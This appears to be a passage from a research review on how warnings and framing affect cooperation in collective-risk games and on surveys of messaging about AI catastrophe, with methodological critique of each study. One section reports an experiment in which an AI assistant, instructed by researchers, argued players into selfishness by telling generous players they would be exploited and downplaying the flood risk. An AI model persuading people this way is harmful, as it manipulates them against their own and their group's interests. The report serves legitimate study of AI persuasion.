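The word "delegate" in the paper's title comes mainly from a comparison between students with high and low trust in institutions. Before the laboratory session, the researchers asked students how much they trusted the Italian government, politicians, local authorities, the European Union, the United Nations, the media and scientists. They split the students into the two groups at the midpoint.

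The migration video's effect on donations to Greenpeace was 0.61 standard deviations larger among high-trust students than among low-trust students, and this difference remained significant after correction. In the game with a 90 per cent risk, high-trust students who had seen this video also grew more pessimistic about other players from round to round, compared with low-trust students (corrected p-value 0.056). High-trust students' contributions also appeared to decline after either video, but this result was not significant after correction (p = 0.21). Capezzone and colleagues conclude that trusting people leave the problem to institutions instead of making an effort in the group.

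This account is plausible, but the data fit it poorly in several places. Most of the pattern comes from the migration video. The disaster video is the closer parallel to a warning of catastrophe, and there the difference in donations between high-trust and low-trust students was 0.16 with a standard error of 0.21, which could easily be due to chance.

The recipient, Greenpeace, is also a problem. The trust index didn't include it or any other campaign group. Greenpeace can't make anybody contribute, so giving it money doesn't solve the free-riding problem that supposedly drove the students away from the game. Students may have donated because a donation does some good whatever other people do.

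Online, right-wing voters' trust in institutions fell relative to other voters' after the combined video. Capezzone and colleagues suggest that, where trust falls, people may delegate by supporting non-governmental organisations as a "third way". But if a donation counts as delegation whether or not people trust institutions, we can't use donations to test whether anyone is delegating.

If people wanted the government to take over, we would expect them to support government action more strongly. In the laboratory, neither video significantly increased support for a set of environmental policies that included limits on heating and a ban on short flights. Online, only the combined video increased support for public spending on the environment. However, online participants with little trust in other people came to trust institutions more after learning about climate disasters, which would fit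 with wanting the government to take over.

A direct test would let players choose an authority to collect everyone's contribution and check whether the disaster video made them choose it more often. Players in Turin didn't have that option, so the experiments didn't measure delegation, which is an interpretation of their results. This matters for AI because much of the debate is about binding rules, and voters who ask for regulation after hearing a warning are delegating much more clearly than students who give a few euros to Greenpeace.

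### Whether participants guessed the aim

Students who watch a film about floods and are then asked to give money to Greenpeace may guess what result the experimenters hope for. Capezzone and colleagues respond that choices were anonymous, real money was at stake in the laboratory, and nothing explicitly connected the video with the tasks. When they asked the students what the study was for, only 6.3 per cent identified its aim, and excluding those students did not change the main results. They add that guessing can't easily explain why normative beliefs rose while contributions stayed flat, though they can't entirely rule out that it affected the results.

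The last argument is the weakest. Saying what people ought to contribute cost students nothing in either study, whereas contributing in the laboratory could cost them money. A student who wanted to please the researchers could name a higher figure and still keep the cash, which would produce the gap that the team found. The count of correct guesses is also strict, because it includes only students who explicitly described an attempt to influence them. More students guessed the aim in the disaster group (7.8 per cent) than in the control group (2.3 per cent). The real donation to Greenpeace is harder to explain as a wish to please the researchers, because students could lose each euro they gave.

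### Frightening people or reminding them

In both Italian studies, the comparison group thought about the Earth's motion while the others thought about climate change. The effect on donations therefore includes any effect that a calm reminder of climate change would have had.

Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, came much closer to measuring the effect of fear alone. They recruited 1,517 Americans online and showed each of them four pictures related to climate change. Half saw threatening pictures and wrote about the future risk they found most threatening. The others saw neutral pictures and wrote about the climate topic they knew best. Everyone then divided $2 between themselves and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, which works to limit climate change.

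The threat made almost no difference to donations. People who had written about a frightening future gave about $1.25 on average, and the others gave about $1.22, a gap of roughly 0.04 standard deviations. Palosaari and colleagues had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and chosen a sample large enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They conclude that a threat adds very little, if anything, to donations compared with just making people think about the subject.

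They also describe an earlier experiment by Shrum in which people who wrote about climate risks donated more than people who wrote about their daily tasks. Together with the Italian donations, this result suggests that reminding people of the subject may matter more than frightening them. The Greenpeace donations are consistent with that. The migration video, also about climate change, raised them by 0.14 standard deviations and the disaster video raised them by 0.24, a difference too small to show that either video worked better.

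The American experiment is therefore more relevant than the Italian ones to a campaigner choosing between an alarming leaflet on AI and a calm one. But its threatening pictures and writing task raised reported fear by only about 0.2 points on a 0–6 scale, and they did not clearly change how severe people thought climate change was. Most participants already considered it severe, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 6. Someone who has never seriously considered an AI catastrophe might react more strongly to a first warning, partly because more of it would be new to them.

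### Fear and the belief that something can be done

Palosaari and colleagues also tested an idea central to fear-appeal theory, the research on whether frightening messages change behaviour. Most of that research concerns health. In one leading account, the Extended Parallel Process Model, people who receive a warning judge both the threat (how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them) and efficacy (whether they can carry out the recommended action and whether it works). When the threat seems high, they deal with the danger if efficacy also seems high. If efficacy seems low, they deal with their fear instead, for example by denying that the danger is real.

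Other theories differ about people who have only a little faith in the remedy. In one version of Protection Motivation Theory, a warning has no effect until both threat and efficacy are high enough. According to the Stage Model, frightened people look for safety and convince themselves that the remedy works, so a threat should increase action even when efficacy is fairly low, as long as the remedy is at least somewhat plausible.

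To compare these accounts, the experimenters gave half of each group an additional text. It explained that a donation of about 12 cents to the Coalition would avert one ton of greenhouse gases, so $2 could offset the average American's emissions for a year. The table shows the average donation in each of the four groups.

| | No efficacy text | Efficacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pictures and writing task | $1.20 | $1.23 |
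| Threatening pictures and writing task | $1.21 | $1.28 |

The group that received both the threat and the efficacy text gave the most, as the Extended Parallel Process Model would predict, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. People who did not receive the efficacy text gave the same amount whether or not they had seen the threat, so there was no sign of the denial that the model predicts when people are frightened and feel helpless. The threat did not affect Republicans differently, though they made up only about 15 per cent of the sample.

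These results do not refute any of the theories. The efficacy text convinced people that offsetting their emissions would be easier than they had thought, but not that it would do more to slow climate change. It therefore changed only one of the two beliefs that make up efficacy in these theories. It also made participants feel slightly more pressured by the study.

The earlier research is no clearer. One large meta-analysis, mostly of health studies, put the average effect of threatening messages at 0.29 standard deviations. A stricter one, limited to studies that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy, found that the effect of a threat depended on efficacy. A climate experiment by Scharks tested several kinds of efficacy message on 1,083 people, but it had little power to detect effects on donations, and its messages did not measurably increase fear. Palosaari and colleagues,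 who review all these studies, suspect that the findings conflict partly because journals prefer to publish positive results.

Health research also applies imperfectly to shared dangers, because a smoker who quits benefits whatever other smokers do. In a collective-risk game, a player's sense of efficacy depends largely on trust in the group. This difference is another possible explanation of the Italian pattern, since a student alarmed by the disaster video could act effectively on climate change by donating but could not protect the group's money alone. The explanation remains untested because the Turin team did not vary what students believed about the other players.

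### Messages about the group itself

A message can tell players how to deal with the dilemma instead of describing the disaster. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,283 people in groups of five in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*. In this experiment, an AI did the persuading and the danger was a fictional flood. In each of five rounds, players received ten tokens and chose how many to contribute. A full group needed 30 tokens, or six each. If it fell short, everyone had an 80 per cent chance of losing what they had kept.

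The control groups made their choices without any persuasion. In the other groups, players made an initial choice and could change it after an attempt to persuade them. One set of groups read a short fixed message that recommended high contributions. The rest chatted for at least 30 seconds with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to push contributions either up or down. In some of these groups, the assistant adapted its arguments to the player's answers on a test of how much they cared about other people's earnings.

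| Persuasion | Average contribution (out of 10) | Rounds in which the group reached the target (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| AI urging cooperation | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| AI urging cooperation, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| AI urging selfishness | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| AI urging selfishness, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 |

Over the whole game, the fixed message had almost no effect. The AI that argued for cooperation raised contributions by only about 0.3 tokens, but the control groups were already just above the required average of six, so this small increase was enough to save the group in about one additional round out of ten. This effect was strongest in the first round and then faded. The AI that argued for selfishness had a larger effect, which lasted throughout the game.

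Møller and colleagues did not vary the description of the flood, so their experiment cannot show what a more frightening warning would have done. They did instruct the personalised AI to encourage self-interested players to contribute by presenting a contribution as insurance against losing everything. These players contributed significantly more than similar players in the control groups. An argument about loss can therefore increase cooperation, at least when the group is trying to prevent that loss, although the experiment can't separate the argument's effect from that of the rest of the conversation.

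The selfish AI tried to lower contributions from players who cared about others by telling them that the rest of the group would exploit their generosity. It was the only form of persuasion that clearly changed what these players gave. The researchers had also told it to play down the risk of disaster, so distrust of the group may not have been the only cause. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about warnings that dwell on how little others are doing, because the people most willing to contribute may also be the easiest to discourage.

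## Group experiments on free-riding, uncertainty and delegation

How people act on a warning depends partly on the choice they face afterwards. They may not know how much effort is enough. They may be able to protect only themselves, or to delegate the decision to someone who can bind everybody. Experimenters have varied these conditions without giving participants any message about the danger. The experiments used games for money or questions about environmental policy, so any conclusions about AI are extrapolated from other subjects.

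### A danger that lasts for weeks

Most collective-risk games last less than an hour, which leaves little time for habits to form. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had 286 people in Spain play one round a day for 28 days. Each day they joined a new group of six strangers and received 100 points. If the group contributed 300 points, an average of 50 each, its members kept the rest. If not, they risked losing everything they had kept that day. Some players faced a 90 per cent risk in the first half of the experiment and a 60 per cent risk in the second, and the others faced the same risks in the opposite order.

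Groups reached the target 75 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 48 per cent of the time at the lower one. Average contributions differed much less, at 52 points for the higher risk and 48 for the lower. The target required an average of 50, so a small difference in contributions decided the outcome of many rounds.

Self-interest could produce this result without any change in norms. If everyone in a group gave 50 points, each player kept 50. If nobody gave, each player kept an average of 10 at the higher risk and 40 at the lower. Suppose a player chooses between giving 50 and giving nothing, and the group needs all six to give. The (1 − p)/p rule for the climate game implies that the player should give if the chance that the other five will give is above 11 per cent at the higher risk, or above 67 per cent at the lower.

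Players' behavior after the risk changed is better evidence that norms mattered. Those who moved from the higher risk to the lower one gave 49.3 points on the first day, while those who had spent two weeks at the lower risk were giving 46.7. The difference shrank by about a third of a point a day, so it would have disappeared in roughly eight days. When the risk rose, contributions increased at once and stayed up. A period of higher risk can therefore leave a habit of cooperation, but in this experiment the habit did not last long after the risk fell. The comparison rests on one session for each order of risk levels, held in June and September, and 20 people dropped out of one session but only three from the other.

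Szekely and colleagues also measured players' normative expectations (what they thought others believed was right), as distinct from their personal normative beliefs (what they themselves believed was right). On eight of the days, players stated how much they would contribute in each of four situations, and earned extra money based on the situation that turned out to be true of their group. The table shows their average answers.

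| | Most of the group think people should give less than 50 | Most of the group think people should give at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the group give less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most of the group give at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Learning that others approved of giving raised contributions by about 15 points, even when most of those others gave too little themselves. Learning that others gave enough, when those others didn't think it was required, raised contributions by about 10 points. This may explain why the disaster video in Turin raised students' own view of how much people should contribute but had no clear effect on how much they contributed. The students did not learn that other students' views had changed too. A warning might increase cooperation more if the people who accept it can see how many others have accepted it.

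However, about 37 per cent of players did not respond to expectations, and 27 per cent gave less when they expected others to give more, perhaps because they thought the group would reach the target without them. Szekely and colleagues point out that telling such people that everyone else is already helping could backfire.

### A danger that contributions cannot prevent

*Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the Spanish result. The researchers recruited 1,280 American adults online and put them in groups of 40. Each person decided once how much to contribute to a common project, up to 20 points. The researchers doubled the total and divided it among all 40 members, so each contributor got back only 0.05 points for every point they gave.

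Most participants also faced a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 40 of their 60 points. In one version each person had a separate draw, in another one draw applied to the whole group, and in a third exactly one member of the group lost. A control group did not face this risk and started with 59 points, so its average earnings were the same.

The control group contributed 11.8 points on average. The groups at risk contributed slightly more, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Whether the members shared the same fate made no clear difference.

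Contributions could remove the danger in the Spanish experiment, but in the American one they went to something unrelated, and the disaster was equally likely however much people gave. The stakes also differed greatly. A Spanish player in a failed group stood to lose 90 or 60 per cent of the day's savings on average, while the threat to an American player was worth one point out of 60. Bilancini and colleagues' result therefore shows that a small background danger doesn't make people more generous in general, but it is little evidence of how people respond to a danger that generosity would reduce.

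They conclude that the risk had no economically meaningful effect, which is a little too strong. Their main estimate for the version with a shared draw is a rise of 0.7 points, with a standard error that is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.7 to a rise of about 2.2. The earlier experiments they review, in which losses were much more likely, gave mixed results. Two found that players contributed more when everyone shared the same risk than when each faced a separate one, and another found that separate risks raised contributions more.

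Participants also underestimated one another, expecting others to give about half of the available points, which was about two points too low on average. People who expected more from others gave more themselves, although they may have just assumed that others were like them. Where people underestimate others in this way, telling them how much others actually give could lead those who match what they expect to give more, even if their view of the danger stays the same.

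### Not knowing where the threshold lies

Even people who trust each other may not know how much they need to contribute to prevent the disaster. This threshold uncertainty differs from strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what others will contribute. A player could know every other player's contribution in advance and still not know whether the total would be enough.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied the problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* and in later work. When players knew the threshold, they could usually coordinate to reach it. When it could lie anywhere in a wide range, they gave too little and almost always fell short of it. Cooperation recovered once the range was narrow enough.

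The game in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, shows why a selfish player may keep a token that would benefit the group more if given. Five players have 40 tokens each, and they lose 90 per cent of whatever they have kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 tokens and each player has given 20, one more token raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. That is worth 0.18 tokens to the giver, because it adds one point to the chance of saving 90 per cent of 20 tokens. Keeping the token is worth 0.55 on average, so a selfish player keeps it. For the whole group, which has 100 tokens to protect, the contribution is worth 0.9, more than the 0.55 gained by keeping it.

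Now suppose that the range is only 145 to 155 and the group has given 150. One more token raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points. That increase is worth about 0.9 tokens even to a player who has only 10 left, so giving the token raises the player's expected payoff. Narrowing the range therefore removes much of the reason to free-ride, even if players are no more generous than before.

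### Whether a warning can restore cooperation

Scientists hope to detect signs that a climate tipping point is near, and Hurlstone, White and Newell ran two experiments to test whether such signals would help groups cooperate. In the first, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), players unexpectedly learned halfway through the game that the threshold lay within a narrower range, though its expected position was unchanged. Removing 70 per cent of the uncertainty had no effect, but removing 90 per cent raised contributions to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along, and more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster compared with groups that received no warning.

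The newer experiment tested how people responded to worse news, that the threshold was closer than they had thought. It involved 750 people in 150 groups, with 25 groups in each condition. Players could give up to four tokens in each of ten rounds. Before the first and sixth rounds, they proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. The warned groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was now close to 150.

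| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | Not the goal |
| Between 50 and 150 | 80% | Not the goal |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| Between 100 and 200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| Between 50 and 150, then between 135 and 165 | 96% | 28% |
| Between 50 and 150, then between 145 and 155 | 100% | 36% |

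The 96 per cent figure corrects the 90 per cent that Hurlstone and colleagues report, which is impossible with 25 groups. The result of their significance test matches 24 successes out of 25, which is 96 per cent.

The warnings raised contributions sharply. Warned groups gave much more in the second half than any group with a wide range and no warning. Even so, about two-thirds of the warned groups fell short of 150 tokens, and warned groups did no better than those that had aimed at an uncertain, higher threshold from the start. Part of the reason is that they had little room to catch up. Contributions before the warning fitted a prediction of about 60 tokens by halfway, and a group on that path then had to give 90 of the 100 tokens the rules still allowed to reach 150.

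Even when players knew that the threshold was exactly 150, over a third of the groups missed it. A player who gave a fair share of 30 tokens would keep 10 if the group succeeded, while someone who gave nothing to a group that failed would keep four. If the group needs all five players to give their fair share, giving is worthwhile only if a player thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other four will too. With a threshold of 100, the required chance is one in nine. A higher threshold therefore makes doubts about others more damaging, even when everyone knows what the threshold is.

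Players' first pledges were poor predictors of how much their group went on to give, but in most conditions the pledges they renewed halfway through predicted this much better. The later pledges may have been better predictors only because players had already seen five rounds of behaviour. Even if a public forecast about AI were precise enough to remove uncertainty about the threshold, a developer could not learn from it whether its rivals intended to keep their promises.

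### Paying for private protection

A person who expects a disaster and doubts that others will help prevent it can sometimes buy protection alone. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) gave 7,504 students this option in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*. The students played in groups of four, with two "rich" players starting with 120 units each and two "poor" players with 80. Over ten rounds, each player could put money towards private protection costing 60 units or a public solution costing the group 160. Anyone who ended the game without either one lost everything.

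The public solution left the four players with 240 units between them, compared with 160 if they all bought private protection. Yet 62 per cent of rich players and 32 per cent of poor players bought private protection, and rich players did so more often in all 34 countries. Whether players had become rich through luck or through their score on an earlier task made no difference.

Doubts about other players could account for some of the gap. A rich player who buys private protection and contributes nothing else keeps 60 units whatever the group does, while one who pays a quarter of the public cost keeps 80 if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails. In a one-round version of the game, relying on the group would give a rich player a higher expected return only if the group's chance of success exceeded 75 per cent. For a poor player, who would keep 20 with private protection or 40 with the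 public solution, that chance would have to exceed 50 per cent.

Groups reached the public target in 1,151 of 1,876 cases (61 per cent). In four-fifths of these groups, at least one player had also paid for private protection and so paid twice for the same safety. Groups ended with an average of 86 units of a possible 240. Sixteen per cent of poor players ended with no protection, compared with 6 per cent of rich players.

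Every group in this experiment had the private option, so the experiment can't show how much better groups would have done without it. Malthouse and colleagues rely on earlier, smaller studies for that comparison. They found that groups with higher first-round contributions were much more likely to reach the public target, as were groups with more conditional cooperators. Early generosity may have encouraged other members to contribute, but generous groups would also tend to give more throughout, even without that encouragement.

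A warning that raised the perceived danger would make both private and collective protection more attractive, but collective protection depends on what other people do. The warning might therefore increase self-protection rather than cooperation. How far this applies to AI depends on the harm. A company can strengthen its own computers against AI-assisted attacks, but no one can protect themselves privately from human extinction.

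### A risky fix that one person can impose on everyone

Some escape routes have the opposite effect. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, studied the idea of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the atmosphere. Critics worry that the prospect of such a fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. In the experiment, 104 participants played 12 rounds in changing groups of four. Each token contributed protected 1 per cent of everyone's savings, so 100 tokens protected them fully.

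In some sessions, if the group fell short, any member could use a free technical fix on behalf of everyone. All four kept their savings if it worked and lost everything if it failed. Before contributing, players knew the chance of success, which varied between 10 and 90 per cent.

Groups without the fix reached full protection in 7.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 29.2 per cent for groups with it, although the model Cherry and colleagues used predicted no increase. When the fix was 90 per cent likely to work, however, the success rate was about the same as without it, and average contributions were lower, though not by a statistically clear amount.

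Cherry and colleagues suggest that players contributed more because they feared another member might use the fix. That fear was reasonable, since 15 per cent of players chose to use it when it had a 50 per cent chance of working and the group had fallen short. If players decided independently, at least one of the four would use it in nearly half of such groups. However, the experiment was small and did not measure fear directly.

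Private protection and the technical fix differ in who bears the risk. A player who bought private protection in the 34-country game no longer needed the group, whereas the technical fix gave everyone more reason to ensure that nobody felt the need to use it. Warnings about AI could work similarly if they persuaded developers that a rival's gamble would endanger them too. But the result at 90 per cent suggests that people who are confident a later technical solution will work have less reason to contribute now.

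### When everyone would suffer the same loss

An AI catastrophe would also be a shared loss, and people may be willing to pay less to avoid a loss that others suffer with them. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, tested this with 91 people in Rome, mostly students. Each had €20 and faced a 5 per cent chance of losing it. They stated how much they would pay to cancel the risk if each person had a separate draw, and how much if one draw decided for everyone in the room.

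Participants offered an average of €2.21 in the first case and €1.92 in the second. The expected loss was €1 in both, so people were willing to pay about twice that amount even when the loss was shared. The 13 per cent gap was statistically significant, but the reported test implies 100 participants instead of 91.

Manghi and Di Cagno interpret the gap as a tendency to see a shared risk as less severe, but free-riding could also explain it. Their description doesn't make clear whether one person's payment would cancel the shared draw for the whole room. Participants who thought this was possible had a reason to offer less and hope that someone else would pay.

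The participants also said how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would give up to remove two real dangers. They offered about €54,000 to remove the risk of a fatal illness and about €42,000 to remove the risk of nuclear war. This comparison adds little, because the two dangers differ in perceived likelihood and in many other ways besides the number of people who would die. Bilancini and colleagues' much larger experiment found no clear difference in contributions between shared and separate risks. So there is at most weak evidence that people are less willing to pay when a warning stresses that everyone would die together than when it describes a personal danger of the same size.

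### Delegation that binds everyone

In all of these games, people decided for themselves. Delegation can remove the temptation to free-ride if the person or institution in charge can bind the whole group. In the four-person game where the experimenters multiply contributions by 1.6, a player who is the only one to give a unit gets back 0.4. If a rule makes all four give one unit, each gets back 1.6. A selfish player who would refuse to contribute voluntarily should therefore vote for the rule.

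Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, let groups elect one member to decide everyone's contributions. Voters tended to choose people who provided the public good at high levels, and these groups did much better than people usually do when each decides alone. This arrangement differs from hoping that a leader will solve the problem, because the elected member had power over everybody's money.

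Getting everyone to accept such power is harder. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players choose whether to join an organisation that would punish members who failed to contribute. Those who joined then voted on whether to put it into effect. In theory, members could benefit from an organisation that included only part of the group, even though outsiders would gain without contributing. In practice, players were often unwilling to set up such an organisation, and most of those that went ahead included the whole group. Developers who refuse to accept a rule unless it also covers their rivals may likewise be objecting to free-riding rather than looking for an excuse.

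Malthouse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which groups could vote to abolish private protection. The groups were often willing to do so, which raised support for the public solution and reduced inequality. People gave up their own private option because the others would lose it too.

Delegation works less well when several delegates face each other. Iris, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game*, divided players into four teams that each elected a delegate. The delegates had to reach a joint target to avoid losses. Delegation slightly reduced contributions. When team members could send their delegate suggestions, contributions fell further, because delegates tended to follow the less ambitious suggestion. Each delegate could bind a team but not the other three delegates, so delegates could still free-ride on each other. National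 AI laws have the same limitation, because a government can bind only the developers within its reach, and its voters may still worry about developers elsewhere.

Delegation sometimes commits nobody to anything and only excuses inaction. People may tell themselves that governments or experts are dealing with a danger, but do nothing to give those bodies the power or money they would need. Researchers can check for this by asking people whether they would support a specific rule that also restricts them.

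### When voluntary action weakens support for rules

Companies can make delegation to government seem unnecessary by promising to restrain themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this with experiments on how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affect support for government regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for stricter public rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

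This gives reason to doubt that developers' voluntary cooperation and public pressure for regulation will reinforce each other. An agreement among all the leading AI companies would be more useful than one company's promise, because it would address each company's worry about its rivals. But if people react to AI safety as they did to environmental policy, such an agreement would also reduce pressure for a law the most. That would be reasonable if the agreement had removed most of the danger, but harmful if companies could later abandon it.

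A test of this for AI would give everyone the same warning, tell a random half about companies' safety commitments, and then ask both halves whether they support a binding law and how dangerous they think AI is. If hearing about the commitments lowered support for the law but not the perceived danger, people would be relying on the companies to handle a danger they still considered just as serious.

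## Survey experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

The experiments described so far concerned climate change, invented floods or no particular danger. Researchers have also given people messages about AI itself and recorded what they thought afterwards. Most of these studies measure only concern and stated support for regulation. The closest they come to measuring cooperation is asking people to sign a petition, which takes almost no effort. These studies can show whether warnings about AI raise worry and support, but they are weak evidence on whether warnings make people more willing to make a real sacrifice that is worthwhile only if others make it too.

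### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, pointed to its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

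Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did.

A small study could easily miss a modest drop in concern, but this one was large. If Hoes and Gilardi divided participants evenly among the three experiments and the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. The margin of error for comparing two groups would then be about 0.08 standard deviations, which is a third of the effect that the disaster video in Turin had on donations.

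But people answering a questionnaire can say they are very worried about everything. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so their attention to extinction could still displace attention to other AI harms, even if no individual worries less about those harms. Money was similarly limited in Capezzone and colleagues' online donation task, where any extra for the environment had to come from other causes. Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence about worry, but it doesn't settle what happens when causes compete for money or attention.

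### Fearful and hopeful articles

A master's student at the University of Oxford compared different ways of describing an AI catastrophe by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because nobody could control them. The fearful article discussed only the risks, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

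The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. When participants rated the risk of extinction from 1 to 7, 9 per cent of those who had read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group (about 27 people and six, if the groups were equal in size). The share of the fearful article's readers who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which may have reduced its effect.

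All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Readers of the hopeful article expected regulation to be more effective, which may have increased their support. Fear was also associated with support for the agency. These results fit fear-appeal theory, which says that people act when they see both a danger and a workable remedy.

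The fearful article, however, had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support the pause. An article about promising safety work gives readers a reason to think a pause is unnecessary. Similarly, players in the solar geoengineering experiment seemed to contribute less when a technical fix was very likely to work.

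Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say they intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months. People stated these intentions right after reading.

The student warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could have caused the differences. The hopeful article included information about safety work that the fearful one left out, so the study partly tested the effect of information as well as framing. The student randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions readers felt, so the people who felt most afraid may have been the ones who already wanted regulation.

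### A longer warning

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a model "thinks", changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and asked for their views on AI before and after they read a packet of three articles. Four packets explained AI in a neutral tone, using either human-like or plainer language. A fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contained excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

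Hou and colleagues report a substantial effect on the views of the 97 people in the Doomsday group, who also began to describe chatbots in more human terms themselves. The questions covered humans losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, responsibility for harm, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Switching between human-like and plain language in the other packets had little or no effect.

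Opinions hardly moved when the neutral packets changed the wording but kept the facts the same. They moved a lot with the Doomsday packet, which changed both the facts and the tone. So new information may shift opinions more than alarming language does, although human-like language is only one kind of framing and is milder than talk of extinction.

Participants took a reading test after each article, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. This removed 3 per cent of the Doomsday group but 19 per cent of those who read the plain-language packet about large language models. Because people were excluded after they had read the texts, the remaining groups may differ in how attentive they were. This makes the comparison a little less secure, but the problem is probably too small to explain a substantial effect.

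Participants received $16.50 for the whole task, which took 38 minutes on average. Few people would read that much about AI catastrophe unpaid, so a leaflet or news item would probably have a weaker effect.

### Signing a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closest to measuring action. In a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The proposal was to test messages about different harms and record both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

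The trial that followed, in March 2026, randomly assigned messages to 3,467 British adults. The messages covered 11 arguments, including job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction. Social Change Lab said in Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* that AI's environmental impacts were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. On the trial's index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

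A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to its strongest argument. If so, a score of 14 means that the argument about extinction moved people much less than the one about environmental harm. The score doesn't mean that only 14 per cent of readers would act, or that the extinction argument discouraged anybody.

Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a small act of cooperation, because one name achieves little without others. But it takes so little effort that a signer hardly needs to worry about whether others will sign, whereas doubts about other people's contributions held players back in the collective-risk games. The overall figure also doesn't show which argument produced the signatures. If each person read one argument, each group had about 315 people, and the signing rates of two groups would need to differ by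 roughly seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in this trial, whereas fear predicted support for a pause in the Oxford study. These findings are compatible because supporting a pause and taking action are different outcomes. Both are correlations, and angry people may have been readier to act before they read anything.

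Warnings of extinction may do badly partly because they usually give the number of victims and don't describe any particular person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics, because readers found them more vivid. A campaigner could tell the story of one family facing extinction, so some of the weakness may lie in how people write about extinction rather than in the subject itself. However, the experiment measured only concern and did not compare extinction with everyday harms.

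### Studies with no comparison group

In several other studies, researchers asked people about AI before and after a warning, or asked them whether the warning had changed their minds. These studies had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being questioned twice or of guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, asked 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 per cent reported more concern about catastrophe and about 80 per cent reported more support for federal regulation. These figures are partly a product of the answer scale, which offered one option for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern, so random answers would have shown an increase 60 per cent of the time. On Wilson's scoring, random answers would average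 1.0, and the actual averages were 1.5 for concern and 1.7 for regulation.

A story about humans gradually losing control of AI raised concern the most, followed by a text about experts' worries, but with only 25 readers per text, the differences were not statistically significant. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of American and Dutch readers that also gave everyone the same material about extinction and compared their answers before and after it.

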